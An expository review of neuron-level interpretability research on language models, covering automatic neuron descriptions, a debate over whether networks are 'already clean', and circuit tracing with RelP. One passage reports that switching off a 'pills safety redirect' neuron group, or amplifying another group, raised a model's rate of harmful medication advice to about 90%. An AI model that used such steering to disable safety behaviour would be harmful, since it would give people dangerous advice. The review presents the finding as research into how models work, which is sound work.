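In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (Transluce, 2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they searched a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages for the passages with the highest activations and, separately, those with the lowest. The passages where one neuron's activation is most negative are about places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. The passages where it is most positive include "eastern sierra" and "east coast".

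Choi and colleagues then gave a language model, called the explainer, 10 to 20 of a neuron's passages with the most active tokens marked, and had it write a description. They generated 25 descriptions for each pole, varying the passages, and kept the one that scored best. Generating several descriptions made a large difference. For one neuron in the last layer, the top passages included a legal notice in capitals, some Russian instructions, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Of five descriptions sampled for it, one about technical information scored 0.01 and one about capital letters scored 0.28. The best, at 0.86, listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which fits "ABLE" in the legal notice and "stabilito" in the Italian. With only one description, the researchers would probably have judged this neuron polysemantic.

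As in OpenAI's project, the score measures how well a language model, here called the simulator, can predict the neuron's activations from the description. It is the correlation between predicted and real activations on 25 passages that the explainer has not seen. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. Twenty of the passages are chosen because they activate the neuron most, and five are random. The random passages lower the scores of vague descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity everywhere.

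To evaluate the automatic descriptions, Choi and colleagues had an expert from the research team describe 100 random neurons from the same passages. The expert could check each attempt with the simulator and revise it, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron. On fresh text, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

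The simulator had been fine-tuned on automatic descriptions, which could have raised their scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a larger model without that training. The automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The neurons and descriptions were the same in both tests, so a score depends partly on the simulator. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and one of 0.38 for about 14%. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may also learn links between descriptions and activations that no human reader would make.

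Describing the whole model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron, and other researchers have since built on the results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used automatic descriptions, top passages and a reading of what each neuron writes to pick out neurons in open-weight models that could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did this better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Descriptions of this quality are evidently good enough to find useful neurons, which is easier than describing everything a neuron does.

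### Cammarata's argument that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Much of it is about InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata had already looked hundreds of times at the grid of images that activate this neuron. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his account of looking again and wondering, for a few seconds, what one thing the neuron might be detecting. He decided it was a V shape.

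If the neuron detects V shapes, it should also respond to pointed things other than cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it responds to things such as a bullet train's nose or a pool table's corner, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's. These responses fit a V-shape detector, whereas a neuron that simply combined two unrelated concepts would not be expected to respond to pool tables. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

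Cammarata also rejects the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, who led the early work on InceptionV1, found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over several neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This requires some later neuron to read that particular combination. Cammarata now says that none does, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

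Cammarata's main experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If the layer had been hard to read because it had too few neurons for its concepts, one would expect it to stay hard to read at the same size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, where larger ones had a neuron for each kind. He did not find that the smaller networks combined unrelated things in one neuron.

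This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the cause in InceptionV1, because the number of neurons did not change. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does. Their neurons may also be hard to read for reasons other than the architectural problems that Cammarata blames for InceptionV1's messy layers.

### Recursive generalization

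Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata proposes that such a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then gains related meanings, each of which can lead to more. He calls this recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but each step between them is easy to follow.

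Superposition would group things for nearly the opposite reason, that they rarely occur together. Many different groupings would then work about equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings would hardly help in guessing the others. If Cammarata is right, the known meaning is a good place to start looking for the others. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes text as seemingly random characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali led to "pr" again.

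A clever observer can connect almost any two things by a chain of associations, so a plausible chain alone is weak evidence. The order in which the meanings appeared during training would be better evidence, because an offshoot must come after the meaning it grew from. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A systematic count that included neurons for which the prediction could fail would make the case much stronger.

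Even where recursive generalization is the right explanation, the neuron can be awkward to use, because someone who sees the "diy" neuron fire still has to check the text to learn whether a spelling or an idea triggered it. But the explanation makes it more likely that a person can work out the full list of triggers without first training a second model to separate them.

### Counting the neurons with one job

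Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says other models gave similar results, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

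These figures are far from the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's project counted as interpretable in 2023. They come from different models and, as thezvi points out, measure different things, though many readers took the difference as a measure of progress. Cammarata has re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, and the Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%.

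However, the two studies of GPT-2 XL used different tests. The 2023 study counted a neuron if an explanation from GPT-4 predicted its activations well enough, while the 2026 study counted it if Cammarata, working with much better AI tools, judged that it had one main meaning. The "ab" neuron in Llama shows how a neuron can have one meaning and still fail the older test, if the explainer describes it as "technical information". A neuron with a clear main meaning can also pass the newer test and rightly fail the older one, if it has many weaker activations that the meaning doesn't predict. So the rise reflects both better tools and a more lenient test, and the two percentages alone do not show how much each contributed.

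The step from 70% to 90% also changes what is counted, from neurons to poles. GPT-2's neurons have no gate and are strongly active in only one direction, so the distinction hardly matters for them. In Qwen3-32B, if 90% of poles have one job, and whether one pole of a neuron does is independent of whether the other does, then about 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still do two different things, one when positive and one when negative. Treating the poles separately is reasonable, since they write opposite vectors and a neuron can't be positive and negative at once, but it raises the percentage.

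Cammarata discusses the choice of threshold in a note to the essay. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose its activation is 10 on the *Titanic*, 4 on other voyages and 1 on steam engines. With a cutoff of 5 it has one meaning, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it has one broad meaning or three narrow ones, depending on how you count. Cammarata finds that including weaker activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a legible neuron illegible.

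There is also no obvious cutoff that suits every neuron. Researchers often study the top 1% of activations. For a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000, the top 1% consists of that token and 99 others on which the neuron is barely active. For a neuron that fires on 5% of tokens, the top 1% leaves out four-fifths of the tokens it fires on. Cammarata prefers to treat each neuron according to its own range. That is sensible for studying a neuron, but it makes a percentage harder for others to reproduce.

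It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could be counted as one meaning or two. Another of his neurons, quoted by thezvi, responds to people feeling vindicated when something they bought cheaply outperforms a pricier version. This may well be a single, very specific concept. But if descriptions can be that long and particular, some will cover what another researcher would call a mixture. Limiting the length of a description or testing how well it predicts activations could guard against this.

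Mistakes can also lower the count. An automated tool found several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the text before each activation, but the neuron was often active because the next word was "boat". Cammarata says that apparently unrelated functions almost always have an explanation like this. In the small sets of neurons he has examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when considering only strong activations. He doesn't place much confidence in any of the exact figures, and says he included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

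### How well descriptions predict strong activations

On 10 November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks in a layer.

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's jobs by what it does in the network, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. They take different occasions on which a neuron fires, trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and group the occasions into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare second mode related to tornadoes. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely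 polysemantic.

This is a better criterion than whether a person can see what some texts have in common, because it depends on how the model uses the neuron. Someone still has to judge how similar two patterns of connections must be to count as one mode, and how large an effect must be to matter.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways. In the simplest test, a language model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy alternative, because a random passage will seldom be about Colorado or anything like it. Distinguishing Colorado from Utah would be harder. Choi and colleagues had already noticed, when people tried out their descriptions, that some uses depend on knowing the related contexts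 in which a neuron doesn't fire.

The 95% figure is also less informative than it seems for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and that the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 51, and the neuron would be active in only one of them. The description could still be accurate, but it would be too broad to replace looking at the activation.

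The simulation test is more demanding because the judge must predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and measured the damage to the model. They then put in the activations that the judge had predicted from the description and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to errors that affect the model more. The result covers only strong activations, so it doesn't show that the description would also predict weak ones.

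New text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. If a description had captured only an accidental property of the top passages, text written from it should not have beaten all of them. The test can't rule out triggers that the description omits, because finding one strong trigger doesn't require knowing the others.

Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports focusing on strong activations, which would otherwise look like picking the easiest cases.

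### The objections

Several well-known researchers thought the essay claimed too much. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he also found the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

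Cammarata concedes much of this in his note on thresholds, where he says that the percentage depends on the threshold chosen. He answers that the threshold matters less than why several things share a neuron. If they are related, researchers can study the neuron directly, whether they count one meaning or three. Nanda could accept this and still ask how anyone knows that the relation is real. On that question, the modes in the November paper are more convincing than the examples in the essay.

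Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, according to the Hindustan Times. This matters most for safety, because a researcher who wants to show that a model has no hidden plan needs to know what its neurons do in every case, including rare ones, and in combination. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Cammarata does not claim to have solved this, and says it is an open question how much combinations matter.

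*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes harsher criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. His criticism was fair to the language-model audit as it stood in October. The November paper has since provided measurements for part of the claim, in particular that descriptions can predict strong activations. It does less to address Potts's second point, because a list of well-described neurons falls far short of explaining how a model reasons.

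The essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who puts the share of a leading model's workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting neurons with a recognizable job and Hilton is talking about how the whole system works. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, so the work should get easier. He labels his further suggestion, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, as highly speculative.

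His general reply to the critics was that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news is good but has limits and isn't a full solution. He hopes it will encourage AI safety researchers, who he said have had little reason for optimism.

### Why a correct label can be incomplete

A label based on strong activations can be right about all of them and still leave out much of what the neuron does, partly because weak activations can add up. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in every 1,000 and of 0.5 on 300 of the others. The weak activations total 150, compared with 10 for the strong one. Whether they matter depends on whether later layers use them. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of activations on each pass raised their model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that on average they matter little, though an average over all text can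 hide particular cases. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the neurons contributing most to a behaviour they wanted to explain had activations outside the top range, where the neurons' descriptions might not apply.

A neuron's meaning can also change with the strength of its activation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neurons in image models by a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single label. It represents one ResNet-50 neuron as 2.45 times "decapod crustacean" plus 1.30 times "wind instrument". Crabs and lobsters have the larger weight, so a label based only on the images that activate the neuron most could easily be correct for those images but fail to explain why the neuron also responds to a trumpet.

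A high score for a neuron's description does not rule out such mixtures either. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, and illustrates it with three neurons from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Their automatic interpretability scores were 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, and the neuron that mixes mathematics with everyday prose scored highest. Three hand-picked neurons can't show how common such mixtures are, and Cammarata would expect broader neurons in a model this small.

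A description based only on what activates a neuron can also miss what the neuron writes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when the model is about to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes "John" in both cases, although its inputs look like a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible. The description that Choi and colleagues' method produced for this neuron doesn't mention "John", because the explainer was given only what activates the neuron.

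Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the stream at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging, but a neuron that adds only one concept can still respond to several unrelated topics. For example, someone using the "John" neuron to detect discussions of the Bible would get false alarms from text about hackers. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the stream would probably clear up some of these cases.

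Finally, a neuron's label depends on the texts researchers used to find it. Shone and Dunlap note that earlier work found different explanations for the same neuron on different datasets, and they give this as one reason the field turned away from neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post responding to Goodfire's work, raises the issue again. The post notes that mechanistic interpretability was meant to help people anticipate how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, including harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Ten billion tokens of ordinary text may contain few such situations, or none. A neuron that fires for Colorado throughout that sample could have another role that appears only on unusual prompts, and any description based on the sample would miss it.

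## Tracing one answer through individual neurons

Labeling every neuron perfectly would not explain how a model arrived at a particular answer, because thousands of neurons are active on any given word and most have little effect on the next one. In circuit tracing, researchers try to find the units that produced one output and the connections between them. Those who traced circuits in this much detail mostly used sparse dictionaries, because neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance on a grammar task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

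Arora and colleagues think such comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Earlier researchers had used MLP outputs instead of neuron activations and had picked out the important units with a noisy method. Arora and colleagues changed both and found that circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE features.

### A test with singular and plural verbs

The main experiments use a standard subject-verb agreement benchmark. It pairs each unfinished sentence with a copy in which one noun switches between singular and plural, so the verb has to change too.

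| Template | Sentence | Near-copy | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

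Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B. For each template, they used 300 pairs to choose the circuit's units and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on that model, and each had eight times as many features as there are entries in the vectors it reconstructs.

Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other one, averaged over the test sentences. To test a circuit $C$, one mean-ablates every unit outside it and measures $m$ again. Writing $M$ for the whole model, $\varnothing$ for the model with all the units ablated and $\overline{C}$ for everything except the circuit,

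$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Suppose the correct verb's logit is 5 higher than the incorrect verb's in the whole model, and 1 higher when all the units are ablated. If the difference is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the difference is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, its completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because no units outside it can select the correct verb. Completeness matters when two separate groups of neurons can each select the verb. Either group alone would be faithful, but ablating it would leave the other group working.

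In a circuit, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidate units.

### Measuring neurons before the down-projection

The first change was to use the neurons' activations instead of the MLP outputs because only the activations have a privileged basis. This alone made circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness.

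Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and the output vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Its effect is one number before the down-projection but becomes $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ afterwards, so a circuit built from MLP outputs needs all four coordinates to include it. In Llama the output vector has thousands of entries, so such a circuit needs a great many of them to capture even a few neurons.

Arora and colleagues found that importance scores varied more widely among activations than among MLP outputs, with more outliers, so a few activations could account for more of the total. The highest-scoring activations were spread fairly evenly through the model's layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were nearly all in the last two. The roughly hundredfold reduction also appeared in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, a wider SAE did not give noticeably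 smaller circuits.

Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. The second change, to the scoring method, closed that remaining gap.

### From integrated gradients to RelP

The most direct way to score a neuron is to change its activation, run the model again and measure the change in $m$. With millions of candidates, this takes far too long. A gradient is much faster, since one backward pass gives the slope of $m$ with respect to every neuron's activation. But the slope at a single point can be a poor estimate of a neuron's effect. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant, and the activation is now 2. The slope there is 0, so the neuron gets a score of 0, even though setting its activation to 0 would lower $m$ by 1.

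Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the slope along the way from a baseline activation $v'$ to the actual one $v$:

$$\text{score}=(v-v')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v'+\frac{i}{n}(v-v')} .$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. On the benchmark, the baseline is the neuron's activation on the near-copy of the sentence. The method needs a backward pass for each of the $n$ steps (ten in these experiments), and the result is still an estimate.

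RelP, short for relevance patching, needs one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to reproduce the step's output on this particular input. In the example, the step turned 2 into 1, so the number is 0.5. That number is also the slope, and the score is again 1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's output in terms of its inputs. Arora's team independently developed the same approach at about the same time.

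In Llama, RelP freezes three things at the values they had on the input:

- The size by which each normalization step divides the residual stream. With the size fixed, normalization is just a rescaling.
- The factor $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$ in each neuron's gate. $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ equals $g\,\sigma(g)$, and RelP keeps $\sigma(g)$ constant.
- Each head's attention pattern, the weights $A_{ij}$. The head then only copies information between positions in fixed proportions.

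This still leaves one multiplication, between the two inputs of a gated neuron. Take the neuron from earlier with $g=3$ and $u=2$, whose activation is 5.7. The frozen factor $\sigma(3)$ is 0.95, so the activation is $0.95\,g\,u$. The slope with respect to $g$ is 1.9, so $g$ contributes 1.9 × 3 = 5.7. The slope with respect to $u$ is 2.86, so $u$ contributes 2.86 × 2 = 5.7 as well. Together they contribute 11.4, twice the actual activation. Each gated MLP on a path would double the path's score in this way, so the score of a path through three of them would be eight times too large. The half rule halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so that the contributions add up to the right total.

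Arora and colleagues used the frozen model only to score neurons. They ran all the final ablations on the original model, so faithfulness would drop if the approximation chose the wrong neurons.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. Results improved slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs but not for SAEs on the residual stream. The gap between neurons and SAEs closed because RelP helped neurons more. RelP alone may not be enough, though. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had used it for their neuron circuits in Pythia-70M, and those circuits still performed far worse than SAE features.

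Many of the chosen neurons make sense. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues found middle-layer neurons at "secretaries" and "near" that track whether the noun is plural. One of these fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, most of the important neurons were in the last layers and concerned the form of the verb. One is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. The automatic descriptions were often vague, so the researchers had to read the top passages themselves to see much of this. For example, the description of the plural neuron's positive pole begins "words indicating qualities or categories".

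The circuit contains only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep working when the other neurons are ablated. Some of those heads must carry the information about "secretaries" to the position of "cars". The 200 neurons are therefore enough to determine the verb only in combination with attention heads outside the circuit.

Most behaviours don't come with pairs of nearly identical sentences, so Arora and colleagues repeated the tests without them, using zero as each neuron's baseline. MLP activations again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The results also held when they replaced mean ablation with zero ablation. Someone still had to name the two verbs to compare, so this goes only part of the way towards tracing a behaviour that nobody has characterized.

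RelP's advantage depends on which components it scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its scores with the measured effects of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for a plain gradient. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. On a public benchmark for finding circuits among whole heads and whole MLPs in Llama 3.1, RelP and a plain gradient method both had an average error of 0.08 (lower is better), while the best method based on integrated gradients had 0.10.

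### Connections between neurons

Arora and colleagues also scored the edges between neurons, because a list of neurons does not show how they work together. Suppose a neuron contributes 2 logits to the answer and has an activation of 4, of which an earlier neuron supplied 1. The edge between the two neurons then scores 0.5 logits, a quarter of the later neuron's contribution.

They compared three ways of computing this: integrated gradients and two versions of RelP. One version of RelP counted every route from the earlier neuron to the later one, including routes through neurons in between. The other blocked routes through other neurons and counted only the direct effect. It did best of the three, as one would hope, because the neurons in between have their own edges, and including routes through them would count some of the same influence twice.

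The reported edge counts are inconsistent. The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, matching the stated maximum of $5\cdot10^5$ edges. They report over 80% faithfulness with about $10^5$ edges, which they describe as 10% of the candidates. But 10% of $5\cdot10^5$ is $5\cdot10^4$, and $10^5$ would be 20%, so one figure is off by a factor of about two. This doesn't affect the ranking of the three methods, and the circuit is large either way. Even 50,000 edges would be 50 for every neuron, far too many for a person to follow in a diagram.

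### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example of circuit tracing uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer it in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced these steps in a Claude model with cross-layer transcoders, sparse dictionaries whose features can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

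They added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. They had already excluded 12 neurons that turned up at many positions in every dataset and so seemed to contain nothing specific to the task. This left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, using the ones that Choi and colleagues had generated for the whole model, and sorted them into six groups:

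| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "state" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match those Anthropic found in a different model with a different method. To test them, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Five of the six groups could change the top answer in a way that fitted their supposed role. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a capital, but of another state. Changing the State group never altered the top answer.

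These interventions are better evidence than the descriptions, some of which fit their group only loosely. For example, one neuron that helps produce "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, and they selected fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons, based on whether the descriptions fitted. They also chose which steering strengths to show. The experiment shows that neurons for these steps exist and affect the answer, but not what the other 234 neurons contribute, or whether someone who had never seen Anthropic's result would have found the same six groups.

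A second experiment left less room for such choices. The researchers took the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, and varied its strength from zero to twice its normal level on all 50 questions in their dataset. Changing this one neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Arora and colleagues found similarly specific neurons in a study of addition. They traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, looked for neurons that contributed to the answer only when it ended in a particular digit, and found at least one for each of the ten digits. A neuron in layer 21 contributed more to a sum ending in 1 than to a sum ending in another digit in 99.9% of comparisons. As a check, they looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3 or 7, which has no use in decimal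 addition, and found none.

The automatic description of that neuron covers the word "and" before lists but not final digits. Earlier researchers had already found that individual neurons track digits this way, but tracing also shows how much each one contributes to the answer. Tracing can therefore reveal a function that a description based on top passages would miss, as long as someone thinks to sort the examples by final digit.

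### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that interpreting it requires better methods for grouping neurons and describing the groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does both without a person choosing the neurons.

The method starts by profiling each neuron on each prompt with two lists of numbers: how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. This replaces the usual practice of looking at the token where a neuron fires and multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often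 affect predictions at later positions. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

Two neurons belong together if their lists of inputs and their lists of outputs are both similar. The system measures the cosine between each pair of lists, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. For cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, their similarity is zero. The system averages these similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear, and a standard clustering algorithm uses the averages to divide the neurons into groups. In the state-capital data, almost no pairs within a group had fully opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs for simpler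 clustering methods. A person still has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 here.

Language models then describe what drives each group and how it affects the output, and the system keeps the best of 20 attempts, much as Choi and colleagues did for single neurons. For the hand-made groups in the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for an expert's, and those of outputs scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. As with Choi and colleagues' scores, a language model made the predictions used for scoring, and it may favour automatic descriptions.

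On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zero-ablating most groups barely changed that probability, but ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the two-step account, this time without hand-selected neurons.

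Dallas seems to be an unusually clean example, as the results for other questions were less clear. For the question whose answer is Sacramento, ablating the "Los Angeles California" group left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points lower than under most of the other ablations. Either the model has other ways to get from Los Angeles to California or the clustering missed some of the neurons involved. For the question whose answer is Atlanta, the top answer was "Georgia" under nearly every ablation, so the model apparently answers this question poorly even without ablation.

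Arora and colleagues also tried the system on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. An AI judge found harmful advice in 28% of replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of a group triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Some of the steered replies were incoherent, including about a fifth of those produced with the "pills safety redirect" group switched off.

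The labels were less dependable than these two results suggest. Switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", made the harmful advice disappear, although the label implies that such advice should have become more common. Labels can also vary for the same group. In the appendix on state capitals, one group is described both as suppressing "factual city answers" and as suppressing "Phoenix Arizona". The grouping may still be sound, but the labels need testing with methods such as ablation.

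All of this starts from particular prompts. Looking for groups of neurons that do the same job across many prompts is a separate line of work.

### What the frozen parts hide

RelP holds fixed several of the factors that shaped an output, then divides up the credit for that output. A neuron gets no credit for any effect it has through those factors.

This matters most for attention. Suppose that, at the end of the question, a head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.9, and that this weight would be 0.1 without a certain neuron. If the head adds 10 to the logit of "Austin" at a weight of 1, it adds 9 with the neuron and 1 without it. The neuron therefore adds 8 to the logit, but RelP gives it a score of zero for this effect because it treats the 0.9 as fixed. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron in GPT-2 Medium works this way, and ablating it reduced a later head's attention to the first token. A circuit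 traced with RelP can show that information about Dallas moved to the end of the question, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

The ablation tests might not reveal the omission. In the agreement sentences, the head that finds the subject has to attend to the same position every time. A neuron that directs it there would have much the same activation in every sentence, so replacing that activation with its average would change little. The circuit could then reach nearly perfect faithfulness without the neuron. On varied text, where the relevant word may be anywhere, leaving out such neurons could reduce faithfulness more.

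Freezing the normalization has a similar drawback. Stolfo and colleagues' entropy neurons act mostly through the final normalization, so RelP would give them scores close to zero, no matter how much they affect the probabilities.

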